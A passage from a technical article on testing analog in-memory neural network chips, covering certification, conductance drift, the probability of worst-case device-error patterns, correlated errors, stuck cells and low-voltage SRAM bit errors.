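The 5% chance of a wrong certificate applies to a chip whose true error rate is exactly at the limit. For a chip that accepts about 3,500 of the test images and gets 12% of them wrong, the chance is below one in a million. An error rate of 10% on accepted inputs is still far too high for most safety-critical uses, and lowering it makes the chips defer more often. With a 5% target in the second step, the chips answered only 58% of test inputs.

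The certificate also assumes that the inputs the chip receives in use come from the same distribution as the images used for certification. For example, a certificate based on daytime photographs doesn't apply to photographs taken at night. Yousuf and Lueker-Boden write that engineers must repeat the certification if the data, the temperature, the conductances or the threshold change.

### Errors that appear after the test

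A chip that passes at the factory can fail later because its conductances drift, so the interval between tests matters as much as the number of test images. *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy* (2026) models drift in a floating-gate memory 10, 30 and 60 days after programming and examines two remedies: adjusting the read voltage and recalibrating the network's normalization layers.

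In *VeRA+* (2026), researchers read out the conductances of real resistive arrays a week after programming, converted them back into weights and tested the resulting network in software. A digital correction brought its accuracy close to the drift-free level. The same kind of readout could help test individual chips, because engineers could run a software copy of a chip's network on any number of images without tying up the chip. The copy would leave out converter errors and any changes after the readout.

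A chip can also check itself in use. Ahmed and Tahoori (2023), in *One-Shot Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks Based on Distribution Shift Detection*, do this with a single stored image. They adjust the image until the error-free network's output scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The chip runs the image from time to time, and if its scores have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, their shift is

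D = ln(1/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/2 − 1/2

D is zero if nothing has changed. If σ rises to 1.1 and μ to 0.05, D is about 0.011, far above the alarm thresholds Ahmed and Tahoori tried, which were 0.0001 or less.

Ahmed and Tahoori simulated 1,000 chips at each error level for six image classifiers and two networks that label every pixel of an image. The test detected random weight variations on at least 99.9% of chips at every level, but it missed some chips with a very small share of faulty bits. They caution that these detection rates do not cover every possible fault.

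Nearly every weight on an analog chip is slightly wrong from the start, so an alarm that goes off at the smallest variation can't distinguish a healthy chip from a dangerous one. Comparing the chip's scores with its own scores from the day it passed its accuracy test would be more useful. A large change could then trigger a new accuracy test with labeled images.

The test in *Few-Shot Testing* (Ahmed and Tahoori, 2024) measures how widely the network's output scores spread, which tends to increase with device errors. If the spread is too large, engineers should recalibrate or retrain the network and run the test again. If that doesn't help, they may have to replace the hardware.

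Periodic tests miss faults that come and go between them, so Ahmed and Tahoori (2024), in *Concurrent Self-testing of Neural Networks Using Uncertainty Fingerprint*, propose testing a network while it runs. *Online Soft Error Tolerance in ReRAM Crossbars for Deep Learning Accelerators* (2024) describes a circuit that checks the crossbar before every multiplication. It applies a test input and compares the lowest four bits of each column's output with stored values to find faulty columns. The check takes an extra cycle each time, and a faulty column does not necessarily make the network's answers wrong.

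### A new error pattern with every refresh

Reprogramming the devices resets drift, but it also introduces new random programming errors, so the old test result no longer applies. If a million cars each reprogrammed their one chip every month, they would produce 12 million new error patterns a year. At a failure probability of one in 10,000, about 1,200 of these would be failures, compared with 100 from the original factory programming.

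The remedy is to test again after every refresh, which a car could do on its own if it stored the test images. Twenty uncompressed color photographs of 224 by 224 pixels take up about 3 megabytes, so the car could easily store a test for severe failures. A set of 4,000 would take up about 600 megabytes, and a manufacturer might prefer to run that test in a workshop. Karfakis and Gupta point out that refreshing uses hardware and system resources. They report that their method for reducing analog errors lets arrays go longer between refreshes, which would also mean fewer tests.

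### Inputs missing from the test set

A chip can pass a test and still fail on a rare kind of input. If one test image in a thousand shows a pedestrian at night, a set of 10,000 contains about ten such images. A chip could misclassify all ten and lose only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Averaging over images hides this failure, much as averaging over chips hides a rare bad chip.

Engineers can reduce the risk by setting a separate pass mark for each critical kind of input. Twenty images of pedestrians at night would reveal a chip that nearly always misses them, just as twenty images reveal a chip that guesses. Engineers can also get far more test data by running unlabeled recordings through both the chip and the error-free network and looking for disagreements. Neither method tests the chip in situations that nobody has recorded.

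Mean accuracy, percentiles and worst-case searches also depend on a test set, so they have the same weakness. That weakness is a reason to build better test sets, but not to stop testing individual chips.

### Defective chips and failures per hour

A percentile limits the share of bad chips, but safety standards for cars usually set targets for the rate of dangerous failures. In ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, the target for functions in the strictest category is fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour of operation.

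At a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, a car driven for 8,000 hours has a 0.008% chance of such a failure, so about 80 cars in a million would have one. These failures occur at random times over the life of the fleet. A chip with a bad error pattern, however, is defective from the first hour, so the share of defective chips is not a rate per hour.

Comparing the share of defective chips with a target in failures per hour requires an assumption about how often a defective chip fails dangerously. If each defective chip did so once in 8,000 hours, a defect share of 1% would mean 0.01/8,000 = 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which is 125 times the target of 10⁻⁸. A chip that performs no better than chance would probably fail dangerously much sooner, and more than once.

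Not every wrong answer is a dangerous failure. At ten images per second, even a good chip with 95% accuracy gives 1,800 wrong answers an hour, so a car using it has to tolerate isolated mistakes, for instance by comparing successive images or using other sensors. A chip with a tail failure may make the same mistake on image after image, so comparing its answers over time would not help. The minimum accuracy for a chip should therefore depend on how many and what kinds of mistakes the rest of the car can correct.

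*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) deals with AI in cars more directly. It covers inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI components. A tail failure doesn't fit neatly into one of these categories, because the device errors that cause it arise at random during programming but then persist like a design fault.

The document describes how manufacturers can build a case that a system poses no unreasonable risk, and discusses both numerical targets and qualitative arguments. It also provides for periodic re-evaluation while the cars are in use. A manufacturer could support such a case with the measured accuracy of each chip and keep it up to date with monitoring records and repeat tests.

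## How probable the patterns found by search are

The research group that developed the worst-case search has given conflicting answers about whether its results matter in practice. In 2022, Yan and colleagues wrote that designers must consider the worst case however unlikely it is. In their percentile paper of July 2023, they put the probability of the worst case below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and dismissed it. In December 2023, they again wanted designers to consider it "irrespective of its probability". In 2026, Qin and colleagues called the dangerous combinations of device errors rare but plausible.

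The percentile paper does not derive the figure of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ but credits it to the 2022 paper, whose public preprint gives no probability for the worst case. A calculation that assumes independent errors supports the figure for the worst pattern and for patterns anywhere near it. However, much milder patterns may also ruin a network, and they could be far more probable.

### The probability of one exact pattern

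Suppose write-verify left every weight error at either +0.03 or −0.03, with equal probability. The usual version of LeNet has 61,706 weights, including its few bias terms, so any particular error pattern would have a probability of 2⁻⁶¹⁷⁰⁶, or about 10⁻¹⁸⁵⁷⁵. Matching the signs of just 333 of those errors would have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

The most harmless pattern of device errors is just as improbable as the worst one, and so is the pattern on every chip that leaves the factory. Designers therefore can't judge safety from the probability of a single pattern. They need the combined probability of all patterns that push accuracy below the acceptable minimum.

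### Random errors and aligned errors

The linear approximation used earlier for an image's margin also works for the network's loss. If gᵢ is now the slope of the loss with respect to weight i, errors raise the loss by roughly g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + gₙeₙ, and the largest possible rise is ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|).

Now suppose the errors are independent and spread evenly between −ε and +ε. Each has a variance of ε²/3, and the rise in loss averages zero with a standard deviation of

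(ε/√3) × √(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²)

The largest rise grows with the sum of the absolute slopes, while the random spread grows only with the gradient's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. If the slopes resemble draws from a Gaussian distribution centered on zero, their average absolute value is about 0.80 times their standard deviation. The worst pattern then lies √3 × 0.80 × √n, or about 1.38√n, standard deviations from the mean. That is about 343 standard deviations for LeNet and 4,600 for ResNet-18, which has 11 million weights.

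The largest of 100,000 random draws typically lies about 4.4 standard deviations from the mean. For LeNet, this is 1.3% of the way to the worst pattern. Even a trillion draws would reach only about 7 standard deviations.

The worst pattern is improbable because tens of thousands of independent errors all take the harmful sign, not because the individual errors are unusually large. A typical random error is 0.03/√3, or about 0.017, so an error of 0.03 is only 1.7 times as large.

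Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent bounded quantities, limits the probability without assuming that errors are spread evenly. They only have to be independent, average zero and stay within the bound. The chance of reaching at least a fraction f of the largest rise is then at most

exp(−f²S/2), where S = (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|)² / (g₁² + … + gₙ²)

If the slopes are roughly Gaussian, S is about 0.64n, or 39,000 for LeNet. The limit is then exp(−196), or about 10⁻⁸⁵, for a tenth of the largest rise, and below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for 11% of it. So within this approximation, the group's figure is correct for LeNet and covers far more than the single worst pattern.

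### How much of the largest rise causes a failure

The failure probability depends on how far the loss has to rise before the network fails and how many weights influence it. The table gives the probability assuming independent, evenly spread errors and Gaussian-like slopes.

| Share of the largest rise that causes failure | 840 weights | 61,706 weights (LeNet) | 11 million weights (ResNet-18) |
|---|---|---|---|
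| 0.1% | 48% | 37% | 1 in 440,000 |
| 1% | 34% | 1 in 3,300 | 10⁻⁴⁵⁸ |
| 5% | 2.3% | 10⁻⁶⁶ | below 10⁻¹¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 10% | 1 in 30,000 | below 10⁻²⁵⁰ | below 10⁻⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰ |

Searches with tighter error bounds give a rough idea of what share of the largest rise causes serious damage. A bound of 0.003 instead of 0.03 allows a tenth of that rise. On three networks, the search by Yan and colleagues lowered accuracy by no more than 5% until the bound passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.003 to 0.009 and was highest for LeNet. Serious damage from aligned errors therefore began at roughly 10% to 30% of the largest rise. For LeNet, at 30%, Hoeffding's limit on the probability is below 10⁻⁷⁶⁰. A better search might find serious damage at smaller bounds, but failures would become a practical concern only if the share fell to between 1% and 2%.

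The 840 weights in the table are those of LeNet's final layer. If a few weights have most of the influence, S is much smaller and the errors cancel less completely. In *ARMOR-IMC*, Chowdhury, Zand and Salehi (2026) simulated a digit classifier whose three layers have 48,000, 10,080 and 840 weights, the same as LeNet's fully connected layers. Its accuracy was 69% without faults. They flipped between 50% and 90% of the bits in one small block of the array at a time. Accuracy stayed at about 61% with faults in the first layer, even at high fault rates, but faults in the final layer lowered it to 30% when half the bits flipped and to 17% when 90% did.

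Bit flips cause much larger errors than those that remain after write-verify, so these accuracies don't apply to programming errors. They do show that some weights can have much more influence than others. If LeNet's failure depended only on the final layer, and a tenth of that layer's largest rise was enough to cause it, about one chip in 30,000 would fail. The probability of reaching a tenth of the whole network's largest rise is below 10⁻²⁵⁰.

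In this approximation, a large network fails either often or practically never. For LeNet, a failure probability between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million requires a share between about 1.1% and 1.6%. Below that range, failures are common enough to appear in ordinary Monte Carlo runs. Few networks would fall into this narrow range by chance, but designers may move toward it because precise programming is slow, which gives them a reason to loosen the tolerance until mean accuracy begins to fall.

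### Harm that the approximation leaves out

The group's LeNet results show that the linear approximation understates the harm from random errors. The worst of 100,000 random draws had 97.34% accuracy. If the errors were spread roughly evenly within the bound, then under the approximation this draw caused about 1.3% of the largest rise, as much as a fully aligned pattern with a bound of 0.0004. But the search needed a bound of 0.009, more than 20 times as large, to bring LeNet down to a similar accuracy of 97.31%.

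Part of the gap may arise because the slopes differ between images. A random pattern can raise the loss on some images and lower it on others, so the average loss hardly changes while images with small margins become misclassified.

Curvature, which also causes the average rise in loss described earlier, probably explains much of the rest. In the percentile paper, Yan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the usual classification loss curves upward, so curvature raises the loss whether an error is positive or negative. Training also pushes the slopes toward zero, so curvature may matter more than the slopes in a well-trained network.

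*Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2024) found that random weight errors had to be roughly 100 times as large as errors aligned with the gradient to produce a similar average training loss. In the linear approximation, random errors that average zero don't change the average loss, whatever their size, so the increase they cause must come from curvature and other nonlinear effects.

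Curvature can do harm without creating a tail of rare failures. If all of LeNet's weights had the same curvature and acted separately, the total harm would vary by only about 0.4% from chip to chip. Every chip would lose some accuracy, and the loss would show up in the mean. But this loss also reduces the network's safety margin, so a smaller unlucky shift is enough to cause a failure.

The distribution of harm across chips can have a long tail when most of the curvature lies along one combination of weights. The harm then grows with the square of a single random sum of weight errors. If that sum is roughly Gaussian, the harm is at least 15 times the average on one chip in 10,000, even though that chip's error pattern is far from the worst one.

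Curvature can also make a network's average error over random devices lower than its error on a perfect device, one with every property exactly at its design value. Roy and colleagues trained 100 simulated optical networks with random variation in their physical properties. On two of the four tasks, all 50 networks had a larger error on a perfect device than on the average random device. A perfect device was unusual for these networks because they had been trained with random variation.

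The two LeNet experiments also give conflicting results for ordinary random errors. In the percentile paper, when device errors had a standard deviation of 0.05 level, 1% of chips had an accuracy below 93.31%, well under the lowest of the 2022 draws. The corresponding weight errors had a standard deviation of about 1.4% of the largest weight, slightly less than the 1.7% for errors spread evenly within a bound of 0.03. Differences in training or in the scaling of the weights might explain the conflict. At larger device errors, serious losses in the percentile paper's version of LeNet were common and not limited to the absolute worst case.

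### From a failing point to a failing region

Engineers would like to infer the size of the whole failing region from the one failing pattern a search finds. They usually start from the nearest failure point, which structural engineers also call the design point. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026) explains that the area around this point often contributes much of the failure probability, particularly when there are few random variables.

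This reasoning can fail when there are very many variables, as in the earlier example of a network with 60,000 weights. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) reports an argument by Katafygiotis and Zuev, based on the fact that almost all random patterns in high dimensions lie in a thin ring around the error-free point. Patterns near the design point may be so far from this ring that they contribute almost nothing to the probability of failure, even though each has a higher density than the failing patterns in the ring.

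The shape of the boundary between working and failing patterns therefore matters as much as its distance. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023) uses test problems with flat and spherical boundaries, each set to give a failure probability of one in a million. With 61,706 variables, the flat boundary lies 4.75 standard deviations from the error-free point, while the spherical one lies about 252 standard deviations away, more than 50 times as far.

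Image classifiers offer some evidence about which shape is realistic. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, added random noise to images and measured how often networks misclassified them. They also searched for the smallest change that caused a mistake. If the boundary is flat, the earlier formula for failure probability, turned around, links the two results:

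distance to the nearest mistake = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, μ is the error rate under noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest mistake is 0.23 away. A typical noisy version of a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, is 5.54 away, about 24 times as far.

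Ford and colleagues found that most images came close to this prediction, so a flat boundary can be a fair approximation even for a nonlinear network. But for one photograph of a panda, the formula predicted a particular mistake at a distance of 0.246, and the search found it at 0.189. When any wrong answer counted, the search found one at 0.024. These experiments changed one image at a time, whereas a tail failure on an analog in-memory chip requires one pattern of weight errors to spoil the answers to many images at once. The boundary of the region of such errors may have a different shape.

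Theory doesn't settle in general how probable these patterns are. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) proves that classifiers whose decision boundaries curve only slightly are robust to random noise, even when small chosen changes defeat them. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) describes settings in which the number of random trials needed to find one failure grows exponentially with the dimension, and another in which the chance of failure stays above a fixed level however high the dimension is. Both papers study changes to the input, but the same two possibilities exist for weight errors.

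Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for a failing region of any shape. It implies that if random Gaussian errors cause a failure with probability μ, at least half of all random error patterns lie within −Φ⁻¹(μ) standard deviations of a failing one. For a failure probability of one in 100 million, that distance is 5.61. At least half of all LeNet chips could then each be made to fail by a coordinated change of at most that length in their error patterns, which are themselves about 248 standard deviations long.

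A failing error pattern can be close to most chips and still lie in a region so small that no chip ever lands in it, so finding one near ordinary chips is weak evidence that failures are common. But a proof that at least half of all chips have no failing pattern within 5.61 standard deviations would limit the failure probability to one in 100 million. A search can't provide this proof because it may miss the nearest failing pattern. Certified bounds could in principle provide it if they became tight enough.

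### Unknown errors and random errors

The effect of dimension is much weaker in a system with few sources of error. The optical processors that Roy and colleagues simulated have 32 variable properties, so the worst combination in the linear approximation lies about 1.38√32, or 7.8, standard deviations out. The largest of 100,000 random draws would extend a little more than half that far in the same direction. In their tests, the largest error among 100,000 random devices was 47% to 68% of the error found by the search.

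The agreement is only rough, because the measured errors include those of a device without variation. It may also be partly luck. When Roy and colleagues used a linear approximation to predict the errors of the devices found by the search, the predictions ranged from 0.27 to 1.79 times the actual values. Several of those devices also had some properties near the middle of their tolerances, whereas under a linear model the search would push every property to its limit.

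Roy and colleagues also question whether probabilities apply at all. They argue that a finished device's position within its tolerances is "unknown rather than random", so a tolerance that serves as a guarantee has to cover the worst device it allows. This is reasonable for lens alignment, since a factory might misalign every lens slightly in the same direction and nobody may have measured how often this happens. It is less convincing for programming errors, because engineers can estimate how likely these are by programming a memory device many times and measuring how the results vary.

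### Errors that someone chooses

These probabilities don't apply when a person chooses the errors. Chowdhury and colleagues consider an insider in the supply chain who knows only part of a chip's design and manipulates its fabrication to cause defects. If someone could set each weight error individually, the worst-case search would be the right way to estimate the damage.

Someone who can only alter a manufacturing setting has less control, because each change affects many devices at once. Fawzi analyzes a similar case between random and worst-case noise, in which an attacker can choose the most harmful change only within a randomly chosen set of directions. In the linear approximation, control over 100 such directions gives about ten times the effect of a random pattern of the same length, while control over all 61,706 of LeNet's weights gives about 248 times the effect.

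Write-verify does not protect against a chosen pattern of errors within the bound, because it checks each device separately and every device passes. An accuracy test would catch a chip that fails on most images, but someone who knew the test images could choose errors that leave the chip's answers on those images correct. Manufacturers can make this harder by keeping the test images secret and changing them.

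They could also read back the conductances and calculate g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + gₙeₙ for the finished chip. Independent errors would almost always give a result within about five standard deviations of zero. A result of 50 would be strong evidence that the errors are not independent, whether because of tampering or a manufacturing fault.

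## What shared, drifting and extreme device errors change

The tiny failure probabilities calculated for LeNet hold only if device errors are independent. Nearly all simulations of analog in-memory chips assume this, usually with Gaussian errors. Yan and colleagues treated device errors as independent "as a proof of concept" when they introduced the worst-case search in 2022, though they noted that fabrication defects have both local and global correlations. They again assumed uncorrelated errors in the percentile paper a year later. In both papers, they say that researchers could adapt the methods to other kinds of error.

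The group's chapter on reliability shows where the shared part of the error gets lost. Yan and colleagues start there from a fuller model:

conductance = expected value + shift common to the whole chip + spatially correlated and changing variations

They then merge the common shift into the expected value and describe each weight by a Gaussian distribution. In the experiments, they center this distribution on the trained weight, so there is no common shift.

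Leaving out the shared part doesn't affect worst-case accuracy, but it can change estimates of mean accuracy, percentiles and failure probabilities.

### A small correlation across many weights

In the linear approximation, errors change the loss by g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + gₙeₙ. Suppose each error averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ, and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. The variance of the change in loss is then

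σ² × [(1 − ρ)(g₁² + … + gₙ²) + ρ(g₁ + … + gₙ)²]

If ρ is zero, only the sum of squares remains, and it grows in proportion to the number of weights. The squared sum can grow with the square of that number, so even a small ρ can matter in a large network. If m is the average slope and r is the root-mean-square slope, the variance differs from that of independent errors by a factor of

1 − ρ + ρn(m/r)²

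LeNet has 61,706 weights. If m is a tenth of r and ρ is 0.01, the variance grows by a factor of 0.99 + 0.01 × 61,706 × 0.01, or about 7.2, and the standard deviation by a factor of √7.2, or about 2.7. A rise in loss that was 4.4 standard deviations from the mean, about as far as the largest of 100,000 random draws, is now 1.6 standard deviations away.

| Correlation between errors | Growth in spread | Chance of exceeding the same rise in loss |
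|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0005% |
| 0.001 | 1.3 | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 7.9 | 29% |

A correlation of 0.01 between device errors is easy to overlook. The shared part of the error accounts for 1% of the variance, so its standard deviation is a tenth of a device's total. If the typical weight error is 1.7% of the largest weight, the typical shared shift is 0.17%. An engineer comparing the same two devices on each chip would need about 40,000 chips to tell a correlation of 0.01 from zero.

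Mean accuracy may reveal little about rare failures caused by correlated errors, because in the linear approximation the average change in loss is zero whatever the correlation. Curvature adds a term for each pair of weights. These terms average to zero for independent errors, but for errors with correlation ρ and standard deviation σ they average to ρσ²Hᵢⱼ, where Hᵢⱼ describes how the two weights affect the loss together. They can then raise or lower the average loss.

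A shared error mainly makes moderately harmful patterns more common, while the worst pattern remains improbable. With 2.7 times the spread, LeNet's worst pattern is about 128 standard deviations from the mean, down from 343. Even if every weight were off by the full 0.03 in the same direction, the loss would rise by only about an eighth of the largest possible amount. In the searches with tighter bounds, serious damage to LeNet seemed to begin at about three tenths of that amount.

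### The direction of a shared error

The value of m used here, a tenth of r, is an assumption. If the slopes were random numbers centered on zero, m would typically be about 0.4% of r in LeNet, and a correlation of 0.01 would hardly change the spread. How much harm a shared error does depends on whether it lines up with the slopes.

Some shared errors do not change a network's answers. If both devices in a signed pair gain the same conductance, their difference stays the same, and so does the weight. If all conductances shrink by 20%, the weights shrink too, but a network made only of weights and ReLU neurons would still give the same answers because every class score would shrink by the same factor. Most networks also contain digital constants, such as biases and normalization parameters, which do not shrink with the weights, so their answers can change.

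Errors shared along a single column can be worse. In a fully connected layer, the slope for a weight is its input times the effect of the column's sum on the loss. Inputs from ReLU neurons are never negative, so for any one image, all the nonzero slopes in a column have the same sign. Suppose a column has 256 devices, half with an input of 1 and half with 0. Then (m/r)² is 0.5, and a correlation of 0.01 within the column multiplies the variance of its effect by 0.99 + 0.01 × 256 × 0.5, or about 2.3, which increases the spread by about half.

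### Differences across a wafer

A factory makes many chips on one wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and properties such as layer thickness can change gradually across it. Neighboring devices then have similar errors, and conductances across a whole chip can be slightly too high or too low. This is the common shift in the chapter's model, but Yan and colleagues give no measured size for it.

Defects, at least, can cluster within a chip. In *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory*, Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues (2022) tested all 64 cores of one chip. Each core has 65,536 cells, each storing one weight in four devices. On each of 63 cores, more than 99% of the cells could reach both a low and a high conductance, but on the remaining core only 98.4% could.

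Independent failures at a common rate would not produce this difference. If each cell failed with a probability of 1%, a core would have about 655 unusable cells, with a standard deviation of about 25, but the outlier had about 1,050. A simulation that scattered the chip's defects at random would spread them evenly over the cores, whereas on the real chip an important layer of the network might be on the worst core.

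### Drift and temperature

Drift lowers the conductance of nearly all phase-change devices together. Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, measured it on a prototype chip and described it by

conductance at time t = conductance at time t₀ × (t/t₀)⁻ᵛ

The drift exponent v averaged about 0.06, so a typical device loses about 20% of its conductance between 25 and 1,000 seconds after programming, and nearly 40% by the end of a day. For the largest weights, a 20% loss is more than six times an error bound of 0.03.

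Joshi and colleagues programmed all 361,722 weights of ResNet-32, an image classifier, into the chip. They read the conductances back at intervals and ran the rest of the network in software. The network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.75% after 25 seconds, but without correction it fell to 10%, the level of random guessing, within about 1,000 seconds.

The researchers corrected most of this loss with one number per layer. They measured the total current of some columns, compared it with the current just after programming, and rescaled the layer's output to match. Accuracy then stayed above 92.6% for a day. A shared error can thus do far more damage than independent errors of the same size, but it is also much easier to measure and remove.

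Even after rescaling, accuracy declined slowly because drift exponents vary between devices and depend on the conductance. Slow random noise in the devices also made accuracy fluctuate. Joshi and colleagues kept accuracy above 93.5% for the day by recalculating the network's normalization statistics from 2,600 images.

Uncorrected drift would ruin nearly every chip, so it would show up in the average accuracy. The rare failures come from the few chips where the correction fails or drift is unusually uneven, and an experiment on one chip can't show how common such chips are.

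Temperature also affects a whole chip at once. Joshi and colleagues call the resulting conductance changes a critical issue for all analog in-memory hardware but don't measure them. They suggest that their recalibration method could correct them too. *Amorphous phase-change memory alloy with no resistance drift* notes that continuous cooling is practical in large computing facilities but not in small devices with little power to spare.

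Random thermal noise in a resistor is a smaller concern. According to the formula in the reliability chapter, its standard deviation grows with the square root of absolute temperature, so warming a chip from 25°C to 85°C increases it by only about 10% if nothing else changes. It also averages out over time, whereas a conductance shift lasts as long as the chip stays warm.

### Wires and converters

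The wires of a crossbar have resistance, so some voltage is lost before it reaches the devices. The loss depends on a device's position and on how much current the other devices draw, which changes with the input. The same chip therefore has different effective weights for different images, so no single error pattern describes the chip.

Wan, Kubendran and colleagues (2022), in *A compute-in-memory chip based on resistive random-access memory*, found that simulations can be too optimistic when they leave out some sources of error. On CIFAR-10, their chip's measured accuracy was 2.32 percentage points lower than that of a simulation that included only the limits of the converters and changes in conductance after programming. The simulation left out voltage loss in three places, as well as interference between wires and limited programming precision, so voltage loss accounts for only part of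 the gap.

Voltage losses also accumulate through the layers of a deep network. When many cores ran at once, the chip's accuracy was 83.67%, compared with 87.03% for a software version with 4-bit weights. Wan and colleagues recovered about two percentage points of accuracy by programming one layer at a time, measuring its outputs and retraining the layers that were still in software. This adapts the network to one chip, so a manufacturer would have to repeat it for every chip.

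Converter errors affect whole groups of weights. A converter turns a column's signal into a number by comparing it with several reference voltages. If the references are wrong, the converter misreads the sums from every column it serves. In *Characterization and Mitigation of ADC Noise by Reference Tuning in RRAM-Based Compute-In-Memory*, Wei, Wan and colleagues (2025) measured 80 converters in ten modules of a resistive-memory test chip. They used the results to simulate several tasks, setting the references either once for each module of eight converters or separately for each converter.

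Testing only on CIFAR-10 would have made one setting per module look acceptable. With that setup, an image classifier reached 87.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly below its baseline of 90.03%. But a simulated drone flew less than 20 meters on average before it hit something, compared with 899 meters when the simulation included only rounding. Separate settings for each converter increased the distance to 691 meters. A larger image classifier also failed with one setting per module but reached 82% with separate settings, one point below its baseline.

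Even this study probably understates the effect of shared errors. Wei and colleagues fitted normal distributions to the measured values of stored zeros and ones, then drew the simulated values from them. These random draws preserve the average size of the errors but not the tendency of devices that share a converter to err together.

Designers can remove much of the converter error because it stays fixed. Le Gallo and colleagues adjust the offset and gain of each converter once and store the settings on the chip, where they work for any network. The speech-recognition chip in *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* can store each weight w a second time as −w. It multiplies w by the input x and −w by −x, which gives two equal products, and adds them so that fixed asymmetries in the surrounding circuits cancel. With this method, a small network that recognizes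 spoken keywords reached 86.14% accuracy on the chip, compared with 86.75% in software.

### Stuck cells and errors outside the bound

A stuck device can be wrong by its whole conductance range. If a weight should be zero and one of its two devices sticks at the highest conductance, the error equals the largest weight. That is 33 times an error bound of 0.03, and almost 60 standard deviations from the mean in a Gaussian model with a standard deviation of 0.017. Write-verify can't correct this error.

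*NeuroSim V1.5* (2025), a paper on a simulator for these chips, uses limits from resistive-memory fabrication of up to 1.75% of devices stuck at high conductance and up to 9.0% at low conductance. At those limits, a LeNet with two devices per weight would have about 2,200 devices stuck at high conductance and about 11,100 at low conductance. In the simulations, stuck devices lowered accuracy more than either device variation or drift did.

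Scattered defects do not necessarily cause a large loss of accuracy. On the chip that Joshi and colleagues tested, 0.9% of the devices with a nonzero target never settled close enough to it, and defective devices were not screened out beforehand. Accuracy was still within 0.12 percentage points of the software version. Many independent defects add up much as ordinary errors do, so most chips lose a similar amount of accuracy, and the mean reflects that loss.

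Clustered defects are more dangerous because they can defeat redundancy. Trejo Pizzo's calculation turned a fault rate of 1% per device into 0.01% per weight by assuming that the two devices of a pair fail independently. If their failures had a correlation of just 0.05, the chance that both fail would be

0.01² + 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0006

That is 0.06%, six times as high.

Ordinary devices can also leave the error bound after passing write-verify. Wan and colleagues accepted a device when its conductance was within 1 microsiemens of its target, on a scale that went up to 40 microsiemens. About 99% of the devices met this criterion. Their conductances then relaxed, mostly within a second, with an average standard deviation of about 2.8 microsiemens. For some target values, the standard deviation was about 4 microsiemens, or 10% of the scale.

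Checking and reprogramming the whole array three times reduced the standard deviation to about 2 microsiemens. If the errors are Gaussian, about 62% of devices are still outside the write-verify tolerance of 1 microsiemens, and the largest error among 61,706 devices would be almost nine times that tolerance. An error bound based on the tolerance would therefore not hold for this chip, nor would a worst-case accuracy calculated from that bound.

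Reading a device can also shift its conductance, particularly at high voltage. When Wei and colleagues stressed one module at 1.3 volts, its low-conductance devices moved toward higher conductance. Applying the measured shifts to a CIFAR-10 classifier lowered its accuracy from 87% to 66%. Normal readings use at most 0.3 volts and caused very little change in 250 seconds, but a chip in a car would have to operate for years.

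A Gaussian distribution is only one way to model device errors. *CorrectNet* uses a log-normal distribution, which it describes as widely adopted. In the usual form, each weight is multiplied by a random factor whose logarithm is Gaussian. If that logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5, about one weight in 740 grows to at least 4.5 times its intended size. Random telegraph noise, which Yan and colleagues discuss in their chapter, makes a device jump between two values. The shape of individual errors matters little in a sum over thousands of similar weights, as long as the errors are independent and not too extreme. It matters more when a few devices have most of the influence.

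### A comparison with low-voltage SRAM

Maps of real error patterns are available for SRAM, the fast digital memory inside ordinary processors. Lowering its supply voltage saves energy but causes some bits to flip. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, used measured error rates from 32 memory arrays. If a network tolerates flips in 1% of its bits, lowering the voltage could save about 30% of the memory's energy.

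In error maps from two chips, the faulty bits are scattered roughly at random on one chip and run along columns on the other. Bits that fail at one voltage also fail at lower voltages, and each chip has its own pattern of errors.

Errors along a column affect the same bit in many weights. If each row holds eight 8-bit weights side by side, a faulty column affects one bit of every eighth weight. If that is the highest bit, each flip changes a weight by half its possible range. Random flips at the same overall rate would mostly hit lower bits.

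Stutz and colleagues nevertheless assume that every bit is equally likely to flip, independently of the others. They acknowledge that real errors can line up or favor one direction, but warn against fitting a model too closely to a few chips. Networks trained on the measured error pattern of one array did not work well on other arrays or at other voltages. Networks trained with new random errors at each step also tolerated the chip with faulty columns.

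This is good evidence that a simple independent model can prepare a network for structured errors. However, the researchers judged success by average test error, which can stay low even if a rare error pattern does much more damage. Someone who chooses which bits to flip can produce such a pattern. In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) raised an image classifier's error rate above 90% by flipping at most 320 chosen bits. Training against chosen flips reduced it to 26.22%.

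SRAM errors are only an analogy for errors in analog in-memory chips. But both kinds of memory have wires that serve whole rows and columns, so analog errors could plausibly run along rows and columns too.

### The number of chips tested

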